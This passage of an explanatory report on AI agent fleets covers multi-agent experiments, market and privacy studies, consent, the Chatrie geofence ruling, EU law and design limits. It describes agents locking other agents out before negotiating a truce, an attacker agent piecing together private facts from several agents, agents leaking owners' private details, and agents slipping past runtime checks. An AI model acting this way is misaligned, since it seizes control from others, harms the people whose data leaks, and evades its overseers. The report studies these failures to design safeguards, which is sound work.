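Anthropic ran the dispute 120 times with each model, and the outcomes differed greatly. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, in which the agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter some other way. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating, so more capable models were not simply more peaceful. A test that recorded only the final truce would miss these lockouts, and an owner might already have lost access or work before the truce.

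The agents in this experiment had broad control over the machines they shared. Most consumer services would not give a stranger's agent that much control, so the details may not carry over. But the experiment also showed that an agent can mistake another person's ordinary request for an attack, and that finding does matter for consumer fleets.

### Personal finance agents that sell together

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates the market because there is not yet large-scale data on how AI agents trade for the public. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and do not run on language models, so the simulation can show what such rules would do to prices but not how real AI agents would behave.

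Kohli took daily returns for 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022 and added agents that invest for many clients. Half the agents reduce their clients' shareholdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them after a 15% loss. The providers' market shares come from figures on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. Kohli assumed the share of the stock market that agents manage, varying it from 1% to 15%.

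The agents' opinions turned out to be very similar. Two randomly chosen clients have the same provider with a probability of 0.66. Kohli took from earlier research that about 0.48 of the variation in models' views is common to all providers, and assumed that 60% of an agent's view comes from its model, with the rest reflecting the client's circumstances. The average correlation between two agents' views is then

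0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49.

In a very large group, the effective number of independent investors is one divided by this correlation, or about 2.0. Spreading the clients evenly over very many providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

In the model, this did not cause crashes, because an agent that revises its assessment of a company usually sells one company's shares to buy another's, which hardly affects the market as a whole. Market-wide selling came from the risk rules, which made many agents cut their holdings at the same time. When agents managed 5% of the market, they caused a fall of at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. That was almost twice the figure for automated advisers that made the same assessments but reviewed each client once a month, although the ratio is uncertain because it comes from only a few runs.

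Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the low slightly shallower because they had sold early and were already buying again.

Kohli then tested ways to reduce the selling, again in the model.

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the worst falls caused by agents |
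|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| Random noise in each agent's opinion | No improvement, and 12% worse at the highest level |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on agents' trading on heavy days | 35% smaller |
| Different risk thresholds for different agents | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller, at no measurable cost to clients |

The combined changes cut the falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. This is unsurprising, because the model's agents follow similar rules and trade immediately, so changing those rules was bound to help. The more informative result is that a mix of AI companies made no difference to the stampede, because agents with different models still followed similar risk rules. A mix did help when false information reached only one provider. The resulting fall was 1.05% if that provider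 had 80% of the clients and 0.19% if it had 10%.

Different inputs helped some groups in the server experiment, but noise made Kohli's agents trade far more without making them sell at different times. A developer who adds variety should therefore check that it changes when or where the agents act.

### Private facts that emerge from several answers

Agents can also do harm when their answers are harmless individually but revealing in combination. Suppose one of a company's agents can match customer numbers to names, another can match those numbers to purchases, and a third handles insurance claims. Someone who questions all three could learn that a customer named John has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and conclude that he is worried about his heart, which none of the agents disclosed. According to the survey *Agents That Know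 Too Much* (2026), controls on individual steps address this kind of leak less than any other.

The example comes from *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), which tested 119 invented scenarios of this kind. An attacking agent questioned several others, each holding one harmless table of data. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan, so the results are close to a worst case. Agents that simply reasoned step by step about each question stopped the attacker in 31% of sensitive cases running on Qwen3-32B, 34% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% on GPT-5.

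Patil and colleagues also measured whether the agents still answered harmless questions that needed several sources, since an agent that refuses everything would leak nothing. One defence told each agent to work out what the questioner already knew and might be trying to learn. It blocked 89–97% of the sensitive cases, but only 53–62% of the harmless requests succeeded, down from a baseline of 64–69%. In another defence, the agents pooled their records of past questions and voted on whether to answer, with any one agent able to block it. This blocked 86–90% of the sensitive cases, and 66–70% of the harmless requests succeeded.

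Pooling the records makes sense within one company. If the agents belong to different households, pooling would create a central record of what everyone has asked, which somebody could search. A simpler option may be enough for stronger models. When GPT-5 agents had a list of sensitive combinations and a history of past questions, they blocked 92% of the sensitive cases without a vote, and harmless requests succeeded as often as before.

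Agents in a group may also leak private information without an attacker. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated 25 days on a social network modelled on Moltbook, with 2,533 agents that each knew private details about an invented owner. After a reply that disclosed something private, the next reply also disclosed something private 12.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% after a reply that didn't. The researchers call this social contagion. Some of the effect may just reflect the topic, because agents disclosed far more in a community for introductions than in technical ones.

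A second test kept the network fixed and sent in one agent at a time. Most models leaked more the longer they took part. An instruction to keep private details private cut GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. An AI model judged what counted as a leak, and Priyanshu and colleagues advise treating the totals as an upper bound. Even so, a developer who tests privacy with a single question and answer would probably underestimate how much an agent leaks.

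### What a population test can show

These experiments showed coordination failures much more readily than new capabilities. A failure is easy to recognise when the testers know the best result. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties, and each agent knew something the others did not. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups running on Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

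Testers have no such measure for a new capability, because they may not know what to look for. Even with a fixed task, it is hard to tell what working as a group contributed. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents share a forum while searching 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They found 266, while agents working independently found 21. But the group used about four times as much computing, measured by the text it generated, and could search anywhere, while the independent agents had assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods used a similar amount of computing per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the group found many that the independent agents missed, though its freedom to search elsewhere may explain much of that.

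Test groups are small because large ones are expensive to run. Running an Opus 5 team once through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The largest teams in that paper had 52 agents, and even the simulated social network, with 2,533 agents, was far smaller than a fleet of two million.

Some results from a small group help predict how a large one will behave. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes how to measure correlated action. The tester gives several agents the same market scenarios, estimates how each one responds to the visible facts, and checks whether the parts of their decisions that those facts don't explain are correlated. By the variance formula, a correlation of 0.05 makes the variance of a 16-agent group's total 75% higher than it would be if the agents were independent, which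 a few dozen runs could reveal. The same formula would give the typical swing in the total for a fleet of two million, if the correlation stayed the same.

But the correlation might not stay the same, and the size of a swing is a poor guide to the damage it would do. Sixteen agents cannot empty a bank, so the testers have to program how the bank and its other customers would react, as Kohli did with share prices. If they program this wrongly, the test can give a false result even when every agent behaves as it would in use.

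## Deciding who must approve a new use

A developer can use lists and tests to learn what a fleet might do, but someone with the authority must still choose which of those functions to allow. Operators usually rely on the owners' consent, which covers less than it seems to.

### What an owner's consent covers

People can consent to things that are theirs to decide, such as the use of their own device, the use of information about themselves, or a risk to their own money. A doorbell's owner can let the company store clips of their own comings and goings, but can't consent on behalf of a courier who appears in the clips.

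Users also cannot knowingly consent in 2018 to a function that engineers invent in 2025. Agreeing to terms of service that mention "new features" does not count as consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which requires consent to be specific and informed.

An operator doesn't need a new agreement for an update that only improves what the owner bought. A reasonable check is whether the owner would have mentioned the new use if asked on the day of purchase what the device was for.

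### Google's location records and the police

The most important recent ruling on what a user's opt-in covers concerns Location History, a feature of Google's apps. The feature logged a phone's location about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on. More than 500 million people had switched the feature on, and they could use it to look up a restaurant they had visited or get updates on their commute. Google kept all the records in one central store but has since moved them onto users' phones.

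Google's central store of location records let the police search for people they had no reason to suspect. With a geofence warrant, the police draw a line around a crime scene and require Google to identify the phones that were inside it at the time. To answer, Google must search every user's records. It received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

On 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He had seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, but the police could not find out who he was. In June a magistrate gave them a geofence warrant for a circle with a radius of 150 metres. It followed a procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

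1. Google gave the police nameless records of every phone in the circle from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. There were 19 users.
2. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied those users' movements over two hours, both inside and outside the circle.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. Prosecutors charged him, and he asked the court to exclude the location data.

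The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to search for evidence. The government argued that it had not searched anything, because Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. Under the third-party doctrine, which dates from two cases in the 1970s, people who give information to a business such as a bank lose their constitutional protection if the police obtain it from that business. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had refused to apply the doctrine to a week of phone-mast records, because nobody can use a mobile phone without creating them. The government said that Location History was different because it was optional, and about two-thirds of Google's account holders did not use it.

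On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn on its location-tracking feature and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not say how often or how precisely Google would record their location, or that the government might get the records. Kagan also argued that because almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, using an app in the ordinary way cannot amount to sharing private information with the police. It also did not matter that the police took only two hours of data, because they could pick those hours from a record of all a person's movements.

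Justice Neil Gorsuch, the sixth, reached the same result for a different reason. He treated the records as Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit, export or delete them, and he compared Google to a neighbour looking after someone's dog.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined parts of it. He thought users had made a real choice, because a phone works without Location History and Google tells them it may share their location with law enforcement. This fits with Kagan's account if the warning was in Google's longer terms but not in the prompt, where most people would have decided. Alito also argued that the ruling leaves no clear line between protected and unprotected records. The police still need no warrant for bank records, although those can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist just as well. He called the opinion "advisory"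 because, in his reading, the appeals court had ruled against Chatrie based on the good-faith exception, and the opinion leaves that basis intact. Under this exception, courts normally admit evidence that the police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves faulty.

NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie will eventually lose because of that exception, but that the decision will matter for other companies. Starbucks, for example, collects its customers' precise locations, and police would now normally need a warrant to get them.

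The Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. The magistrate had approved the whole procedure in advance, but the police picked the nine users and then the three without going back to the magistrate. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. She noted that the police first asked for more data on all 19 people and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine people they chose had travelled to or from places including homes, a school and a hospital. It is also unclear whether any geofence warrant can be valid, and whether the same reasoning protects the words people type into a search engine.

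*Chatrie* rejects the idea that opting in to a service means agreeing to whatever the police later do with the data. But it restricts only the government, so Google could have built a new product on the same records without asking a judge. A warrant also covers only one investigation, so no magistrate was ever asked whether a system that could find everyone near a given place should exist.

### Five possible approvers

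An operator that wants to add a function could ask the owners again. Ring does this with Fire Watch, where owners agree separately to share snapshots of each fire. Fresh consent works well when the owner bears most of the risk, such as when an AI agent gets access to its owner's bank account, but it protects bystanders much less. If only a fifth of the camera owners in the invented town described earlier agreed to a new search, someone who walked past 40 houses would still have about a 33% chance of being recorded at least once (1 − 0.99^40). The operator also chooses the wording and timing of the question, as Google did with its prompts.

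Bystanders have the strongest claim to be asked about a camera search. They are also the hardest to ask, because a doorbell camera records passers-by before anyone can get their agreement. Using face recognition to respect the wishes of people who had refused would require scanning everybody's face.

Illinois requires consent from bystanders for some kinds of data. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a private company that collects face scans, fingerprints or similar measurements must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and then get a written release from them. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award for repeated scans by the same company.

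A courier is unlikely to sign a release at every door, so for doorbells this consent rule works much like a ban, as the reports about Familiar Faces in Illinois suggest. It would stop a search for a lost child as well as a search by a stalker. It also leaves a large gap, because it doesn't cover software that searches for people by their clothing, such as a red jacket and a blue rucksack, without measuring their bodies.

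An elected body can decide on behalf of bystanders because it represents them, and it can attach conditions. Since 2019, San Francisco's departments have needed approval from the city's elected board before using new surveillance technology, although in 2024 voters allowed the police to use it for about a year before seeking approval. The rule does not cover private companies' cameras. Similarly, employees in German workplaces elect a works council, and an employer needs the council's agreement or a decision from a conciliation board before introducing technology to monitor staff.

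Representative bodies are slow, and a majority can approve something that mainly harms a minority. Legislators can also cause creep, as Sweden's did when they widened surveillance powers step by step. And when a fleet spans thousands of towns, each council can speak only for its own residents.

A regulator can examine confidential designs and compare one company with another. Under the GDPR, a company must consult the data-protection authority before it starts processing personal data if an assessment finds a high risk that the company cannot reduce. The authority normally has eight weeks to reply. But the company does the assessment itself, and if it finds no high risk, it doesn't have to consult the authority. Regulators also look for the harms in their own field, so a privacy authority is unlikely to notice a possible run on a bank.

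The operator can decide fastest and is the best informed. If Google had needed permission from a hundred legislatures, its earthquake alerts would probably reach far fewer people. But the operator profits from new functions and bears little of the harm. Ring's decision to start searching for dogs shows how much one company can change by itself.

Who must approve a new use should depend on whom it could harm and how seriously. Owners can approve uses that mainly affect them. If the harm would fall on bystanders, the decision belongs to a body that answers to them, or to a regulator that body has appointed. The operator can decide alone when the possible harm is small and easy to undo.

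### European purpose limitation

European law deals with function creep most directly through purpose limitation. Under the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them. A company that wants to reuse data without fresh consent, or a law that allows the reuse, has to consider:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one
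- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- how sensitive the data is
- what the new use could do to those people
- whether safeguards such as encryption are in place

The earlier example of a baby monitor that counts coughs shows how hard the test can be to apply. The link between the original use and the new one is weak, because parents bought the device to hear their baby cry, and data about a child's health is especially sensitive. In the company's favour, a weekly map by postcode would do little harm to any one family, and the GDPR has looser rules for statistical uses with proper safeguards. Two honest lawyers could disagree about the result. The company applies the test first, and a regulator or court may review its answer years later, if at all.

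The GDPR can also protect people who never bought the device. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled, under the GDPR's predecessor, that filming a public street with a home camera goes beyond purely household activity. The camera's owner can therefore have legal duties to passers-by.

AI agents strain purpose limitation because their tasks are open-ended. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, which describes agentic AI as pursuing goals rather than isolated tasks. If someone tells an agent to sort out their finances, it decides along the way which data to use. A purpose as broad as "helping the user" would permit almost anything, and in January 2026 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office warned that organisations might define purposes too broadly in order to leave room for such agents.

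### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It does not define AI agents, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that they meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system.

Two terms in the Act matter for function creep. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider, usually the developer, intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is a use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

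*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the Act's reliance on a fixed intended purpose its "foundational flaw", because agents keep finding new ways to reach a goal. It adds that the Act's definitions give no clear way to assign liability for emergent behaviour. The wording about interaction with other AI systems partly addresses this criticism, since it describes what happens in a fleet. The larger problem is that the duty to plan for foreseeable misuse covers so few systems. It applies to providers only if their system is high-risk, meaning it is part of certain regulated products or has a use on the Act's list, such as recruitment, credit scoring or identifying people remotely by their faces. Neither a dog search nor a shopping agent is on the list.

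Gradual changes in how an AI system is used can make it high-risk under the EU AI Act. A company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's duties. A doorbell network that began searching for people's faces would probably count as high-risk.

Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company that launched a face search today would have about a year before the high-risk rules applied, but it would already have to comply with the GDPR and with the Act's prohibitions, which have been in force since February 2025.

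The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including those behind most AI agents, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Developers of the most powerful models must assess large-scale risks, including misuse after release. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this requirement could in principle cover the misuse of agents, but that a model's development may give little sign of how people will later combine agents or steer them through a series of harmless-looking tasks.

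The 2026 amendment helps when one company makes both the model and the agent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the EU's AI Office now has sole authority over such systems, even if different firms in the same corporate group build the two parts. Systems that combine agents and models from unrelated companies, such as open-source agents that run on several companies' models, have no single supervisor.

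These rules can all fail to cover what a whole fleet of agents does collectively. When ten thousand households' agents rush to buy heating oil on the same evening, none of the rules clearly requires anyone's approval.

| Rule | What brings it into play | Why the run on heating oil escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's consent | A new use of the owner's agent | Each owner asked for oil |
| Fourth Amendment | A search by the government | The government searched nothing |
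| Illinois biometric law | A company's scan of a face or similar feature | Nobody's body was measured |
| Purpose limitation | Reuse of personal data for an incompatible purpose | Each agent used its owner's data to buy that owner's oil |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | A listed use or a regulated product | Household shopping is not on the list |

### Whether anyone can be responsible

If nobody approved a harmful outcome, perhaps nobody can be responsible for it either. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove this for some groups of people and AI agents. They set four conditions that any fair division of responsibility must meet:

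1. Only those who helped to cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share exceeds their ability to foresee the outcome.
3. At least one party has more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and agents react to one another. Each agent's score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how much the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the joint outcome better than 1 − Λ. The shares of n members can then total at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than the required total of 1 if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n.

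For a loop of three, the limit on Λ is two-thirds. The paper's invented trading firm has a Λ of 0.621, so the shares could total up to about 114% and a full division of responsibility is possible. If Λ rose to 0.70, the shares could total only 90%, and a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody. An invented hospital system has a Λ of 0.175, far below the limit. In a third example, officials review what the AI produces but nothing flows back to it, so there is no loop and the theorem does not apply. The paper also tests the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which checks that the model is consistent but not that real systems behave like it.

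The cap on foresight is the weakest step. The paper measures foresight as the probability of the outcome, given what someone knows and does. People can often tell that a kind of event is likely without knowing the steps that lead to it. If most fleets of hurried buying agents cause a price jump, their developer can foresee one even if each agent's reasoning is private. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the background probability of such an event, but the main proof leaves it out. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about the law, that a company deploying agents ought to know they can exceed their instructions and do irreversible things because published incidents already describe this.

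Under strict liability, the second condition does not apply. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does even if they took every precaution, and they do not pay less because the escape was unlikely. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would apply strict product liability to agents that drift from their tasks, along with the rules on when employers are liable for what their staff do. Under those rules, a delivery driver's employer usually pays if the driver causes an accident on a short detour, but not if the driver had abandoned the deliveries to spend the day at the beach.

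A new EU directive on product liability will extend strict liability to software, including AI. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a higher oil bill or for being followed across town. So although strict liability answers the theorem in principle, many harms from fleets would still go uncompensated.

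Operators also pose a difficulty for the theorem. The proof gives no share to anyone outside the loop, on the ground that nothing they do affects the outcome. Moltbook's operators took no part in the agents' conversations, yet posting fell by almost half after they rewrote one file. A company that writes the instructions and can switch off the service affects the outcome, so it belongs in the calculation. *Operational Agency* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in law. Even if nobody can trace a harm to one agent's owner, the platform chose to let agents interact without moderation, and a court can ask whether that choice was careless.

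Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole. Courts already do something like this when they let a victim recover the full sum from any one of several defendants.

The theorem's warning matters most when an agent has no operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the gap in responsibility when an agent causes harm and nobody can find its owner. Naming a responsible party before an agent is deployed is therefore safer. But paying for harm does not give that party the right to decide on a new use. A camera company that promises to compensate everyone it wrongly identifies still needs permission to search the street.

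### Approving a camera search and a savings agent

Suppose a doorbell company wants its cameras to search for missing people with dementia, using photos of their faces. Suppose the company behind the earlier assistant with two million users wants the assistant to move each user's savings automatically to whichever bank pays the most interest.

| Possible approver | Camera search for a missing person | Automatic savings transfers |
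|---|---|---|
| Owners | Must agree afresh to the use of their cameras | Must agree, since the money is theirs |
| Bystanders | Impossible to ask everyone who walks past | Impossible to ask a bank's other customers |
| Elected body | Decides whether the search may exist, and for whom | Gives a regulator the power to decide |
| Regulator | Checks error rates and how officials use the search | Decides, because it can see the risk to banks |
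| Operator | Can refuse or set stricter rules | Can refuse or set stricter rules |

The camera search would help people in real danger, and a person with early dementia could agree to it in advance. But it would scan the face of everyone who walked past, so approval from the owners and the missing person is not enough. An elected body should decide, and might allow searches only for people at serious risk whom someone has reported missing. An official outside the company should then approve each search, partly because a violent husband might report his wife missing to find her.

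*Chatrie* suggests that each expansion of a search should need its own approval. The magistrate in that case approved three steps at once and let the police choose whose records to examine more closely. If searchers want to extend a camera search from three streets to the whole city, they should have to go back to the official. If the company later wants to search for shoplifters, the elected body should decide again, because that is a new function.

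The savings transfers could harm banks even if every user consents to moving their own money. In the earlier example of a bank with 300,000 customers, about 15,000 would use the assistant. If each had $10,000 in savings, a slightly better rate elsewhere could take $150 million out of the bank in a day. Each transfer would make sense for the person making it, and a privacy regulator would have no reason to object. The company should therefore take the plan to the banking regulator before launch, with an estimate of how much money could leave one bank and how quickly. If the regulator has no power to approve or refuse the plan, the company can still ask for its advice but should not describe that advice as permission.

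## Building limits into the product

A regulator's conditions constrain a company only while someone enforces them. A developer can also design the product so that an unwanted function is difficult or impossible, no matter who later asks for it. Such limits usually make the product less useful to the people who bought it.

### Google's move of location records onto phones

Google's *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps*, a December 2023 blog post, announced that phones would store the location records Google had previously kept centrally. Users could still back up their records to Google's servers, encrypted so that even Google couldn't read them. Google also cut the default period before automatic deletion from 18 months to three for people turning on Location History for the first time.

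By July 2025 Google had deleted all the records in its central store or moved them to users' phones, according to its brief in *Chatrie* (Google, 2026). Google can no longer answer a geofence warrant from Location History because it has no central store to search.

The brief describes some of the requests Google had been fighting. In one, investigators wanted the records of everyone in seven areas of Albuquerque, New Mexico, totaling 489 acres. The request would have covered more than 3,000 users, including over a thousand at a funeral service, but not the main suspect, who had never turned on Location History. Another request covered 25 square miles around Vail and Aspen, Colorado, including nearly 80 hotels.

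Starting in 2022, Google objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants, and in over 2,500 of those cases the investigators never replied. That protection depended on Google's lawyers reading each warrant and on the company being willing to refuse, neither of which is needed when the records are stored on phones.

The change also ended searches that had helped solve crimes. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a case in which Location History revealed who was at the scene when someone robbed a postal worker.

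Users lost some convenience and, in some cases, years of records. They can no longer see their Timeline, as the feature is now called, on a computer. Google warned on a help page that changes made on one phone would not appear on another, and that people who missed the deadline for moving their data might lose it. Android Authority reported that some users lost many years of records even though they had chosen to keep them. In March 2025 a technical fault at Google deleted more Timeline data (Android Authority, *Google says it may have accidentally deleted your Google Maps Timeline data*, 2025). People without a backup could not recover it, and backup was off by default. At the time, users had to turn off automatic deletion to get a backup, so they had to choose between protecting their data from loss and keeping a short history.

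Investigators still have other ways to find out who was near a crime. One is a "tower dump", in which a phone company lists every phone that connected to particular masts in a given period. Criminal Legal News says that location searches "migrated" to such sources when Google's store closed. Matthew Tokson, a law professor quoted in EPIC's *US Supreme Court Hears Whether Smartphone Location Data Warrants Infringe Users’ Privacy* (2026), says the government increasingly seeks location data from phone providers and other companies. EPIC's *Google’s Location Data Move Will Reshape Geofence Warrant Use* (2023) says Google itself may still collect locations from searches and other apps. Keeping data on the device therefore removes a capability that depends on pooled data only if the operator has no second copy and nobody else holds a good substitute.

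### What a default does

Suppose the cameras in the invented town from the coverage calculation ship with search turned off. The table shows the chance that a camera included in the search records someone who walks past 40 houses.

| Camera owners who take part | At least one sighting | Two or more sightings |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 60% |
| A third | 49% | 14% |
| A tenth | 18% | 1.7% |

If the feature is off by default and only a tenth of owners switch it on, the search can seldom follow a person, because that takes at least two sightings. This protects bystanders without requiring them to do anything. However, it also makes the search much less useful for finding lost dogs, because they are less likely to be spotted too.

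The middle row reflects Location History. This setting was also off by default, but about a third of Google's users turned it on after the repeated prompts described in *Chatrie*. A default of "off" therefore limits a fleet much less if the operator keeps asking users to turn the feature on.

### Short retention and deleted keys

An operator that deletes recordings after a few hours cannot search last month's. The drawback is that an owner who discovers a theft a week later has no video of it.

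Short retention periods can fail because deleting a file often only marks its space as free, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. In February 2026, investigators were looking for Nancy Guthrie, who had apparently been abducted from her Arizona home. She had a Google Nest doorbell but no subscription. Without one, according to Tom's Guide, the doorbell keeps about three hours of clips. The sheriff first said there was no video, but days later the FBI's director announced that investigators had recovered some from "residual data located in backend systems" (Fortune, 2026). Few people would object to that use, but the same data could have helped somebody with a worse purpose, and the owner had no way of knowing it existed.

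Destroying an encryption key is a more reliable form of deletion, because any leftover video is unreadable without it. The encryption Ring (2026) began to roll out in September relies on this. It works only if Ring deletes every copy of a key after the 24 hours, including any in its backups.

End-to-end encryption also prevents searches during those 24 hours. Consumer Reports notes that police could not get readable footage from Ring even with a legal order, although they could serve an order on the camera's owner. They would have to approach owners one at a time, which rules out a central search but still allows ordinary investigation of a known address.

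Ring lists about 20 features that stop working under end-to-end encryption. Besides the AI features, owners lose continuous recording, shared access for other household members, and the ability to watch their cameras on an Amazon Echo Show. Consumer Reports suggests that this may be too much to give up. The loss of video search follows from the design, but some other losses, such as shared access, seem to exist because Ring has not done the engineering work to prevent them. A household could in principle share keys among its phones.

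### Totals with added noise

Some useful functions need only a total, such as a city planner's hourly counts of people in a busy square. But exact totals can still expose someone. If the count is 41 with Priya's data and 40 without it, anyone who sees both numbers knows she was there.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. The strength of the protection depends on a number, ε (epsilon). Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any possible answer by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. For a simple count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and has a standard deviation of √2/ε.

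With ε at 0.5, the factor is about 1.65 and the noise is typically about 2.8. A count of the 500 assistant users at the demonstration in the earlier example might come out as 497 or 504. Either figure is accurate enough for a planner, who could learn very little from it about whether Priya was there. The same amount of noise would make a count of three people in a side street nearly worthless.

Repeated answers weaken the protection. If the operator publishes 1,000 counts of the same crowd, each with fresh noise, their average is typically within about 0.1 of the truth. The operator therefore has to set a total ε for all its answers and stop answering when it reaches that total. The noise protects only the published figures, so if the operator keeps the exact records, the police or an intruder can still try to get them.

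The phones can add the noise themselves instead. In the simplest version, the operator asks every phone a yes-or-no question, and each phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it sends "yes" or "no" at random. The operator subtracts the "yes" answers expected by chance, a quarter of the number of phones, and doubles the remainder to estimate the true number of "yes" answers.

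With two million phones, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 1,225. If 50,000 users have flu, the operator can usually measure the outbreak to within about 5%. If 500 users are at a demonstration, the standard deviation is more than twice the size of the crowd, so the operator cannot tell that a demonstration is happening. This limit fails if the operator can restrict the query to fewer phones. Among the 20,000 phones in one town, the standard deviation falls to about 122, and the operator can easily detect a crowd of 500.

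### Permissions and rules on sequences of actions

Developers usually restrict AI agents with instructions or permissions. An instruction such as "never share medical details" makes a bad action less likely but cannot prevent it. Limiting permissions can, because an agent with no access to email cannot send any. Narrow permissions take little work to set up and developers understand them well, but each restriction blocks a whole kind of action, including its harmless uses.

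Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give an example that permissions handle badly. An office agent is allowed to read the customer database and to email people outside the company. Either action alone is harmless, but if the agent reads the database and then emails an outsider, it may be leaking customers' data. Removing either permission would prevent this leak but could also stop the agent from doing its job.

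Their solution, which they call "policies on paths", applies rules to a sequence of actions. Software outside the agent holds up each action the agent proposes until it has checked the rules. A rule can take account of four things: which agent is acting, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The result is a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that the action would break that rule. If the rules give p₁, p₂ and so on, the combined score is

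1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Suppose the company rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 5, and the agent has read a file rated 4. If the agent then proposes sending an email outside the company, the rule against leaks gives a score of 4/5, or 0.8. If another rule gives 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.82, and the software might block the email or ask a person to approve it. If the agent had read nothing sensitive, the leak rule would give 0 and the agent could send the email.

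A shared record lets the software enforce limits across several agents. At a financial firm, one agent advises on confidential deals and another trades shares, with a barrier between them because trading on knowledge of the deals would be illegal. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then asks the trading agent to do a task for it. Neither has exceeded its permissions, but the request may carry restricted information across the barrier. Since the shared record shows that the advisory agent has seen deal data, the software can stop the request.

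Rules that look reasonable one at a time can together block too much. If 50 rules each give an action a score of 0.02, the combined score is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules for a while without enforcing them, to see what they would have blocked. If the checking software fails, the organisation has to either stop all its agents or let them run unchecked. An agent that can write and run code might bypass the software, and one with a long memory might learn to reach a forbidden result while keeping every step below the threshold.

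The proposal includes no experiments. Two of its three authors are at Kyvvu, a Dutch company developing a product of this kind, and they say that its scores so far measure seriousness and have not been tested as probabilities. The framework also covers only one organisation. Applying it to agents from thousands of households would require a shared record of what all those agents had read and done. Whoever kept that record could search it centrally, which could create a worse aggregate function than the one being remedied.

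### Identifiers, caps and varied timing

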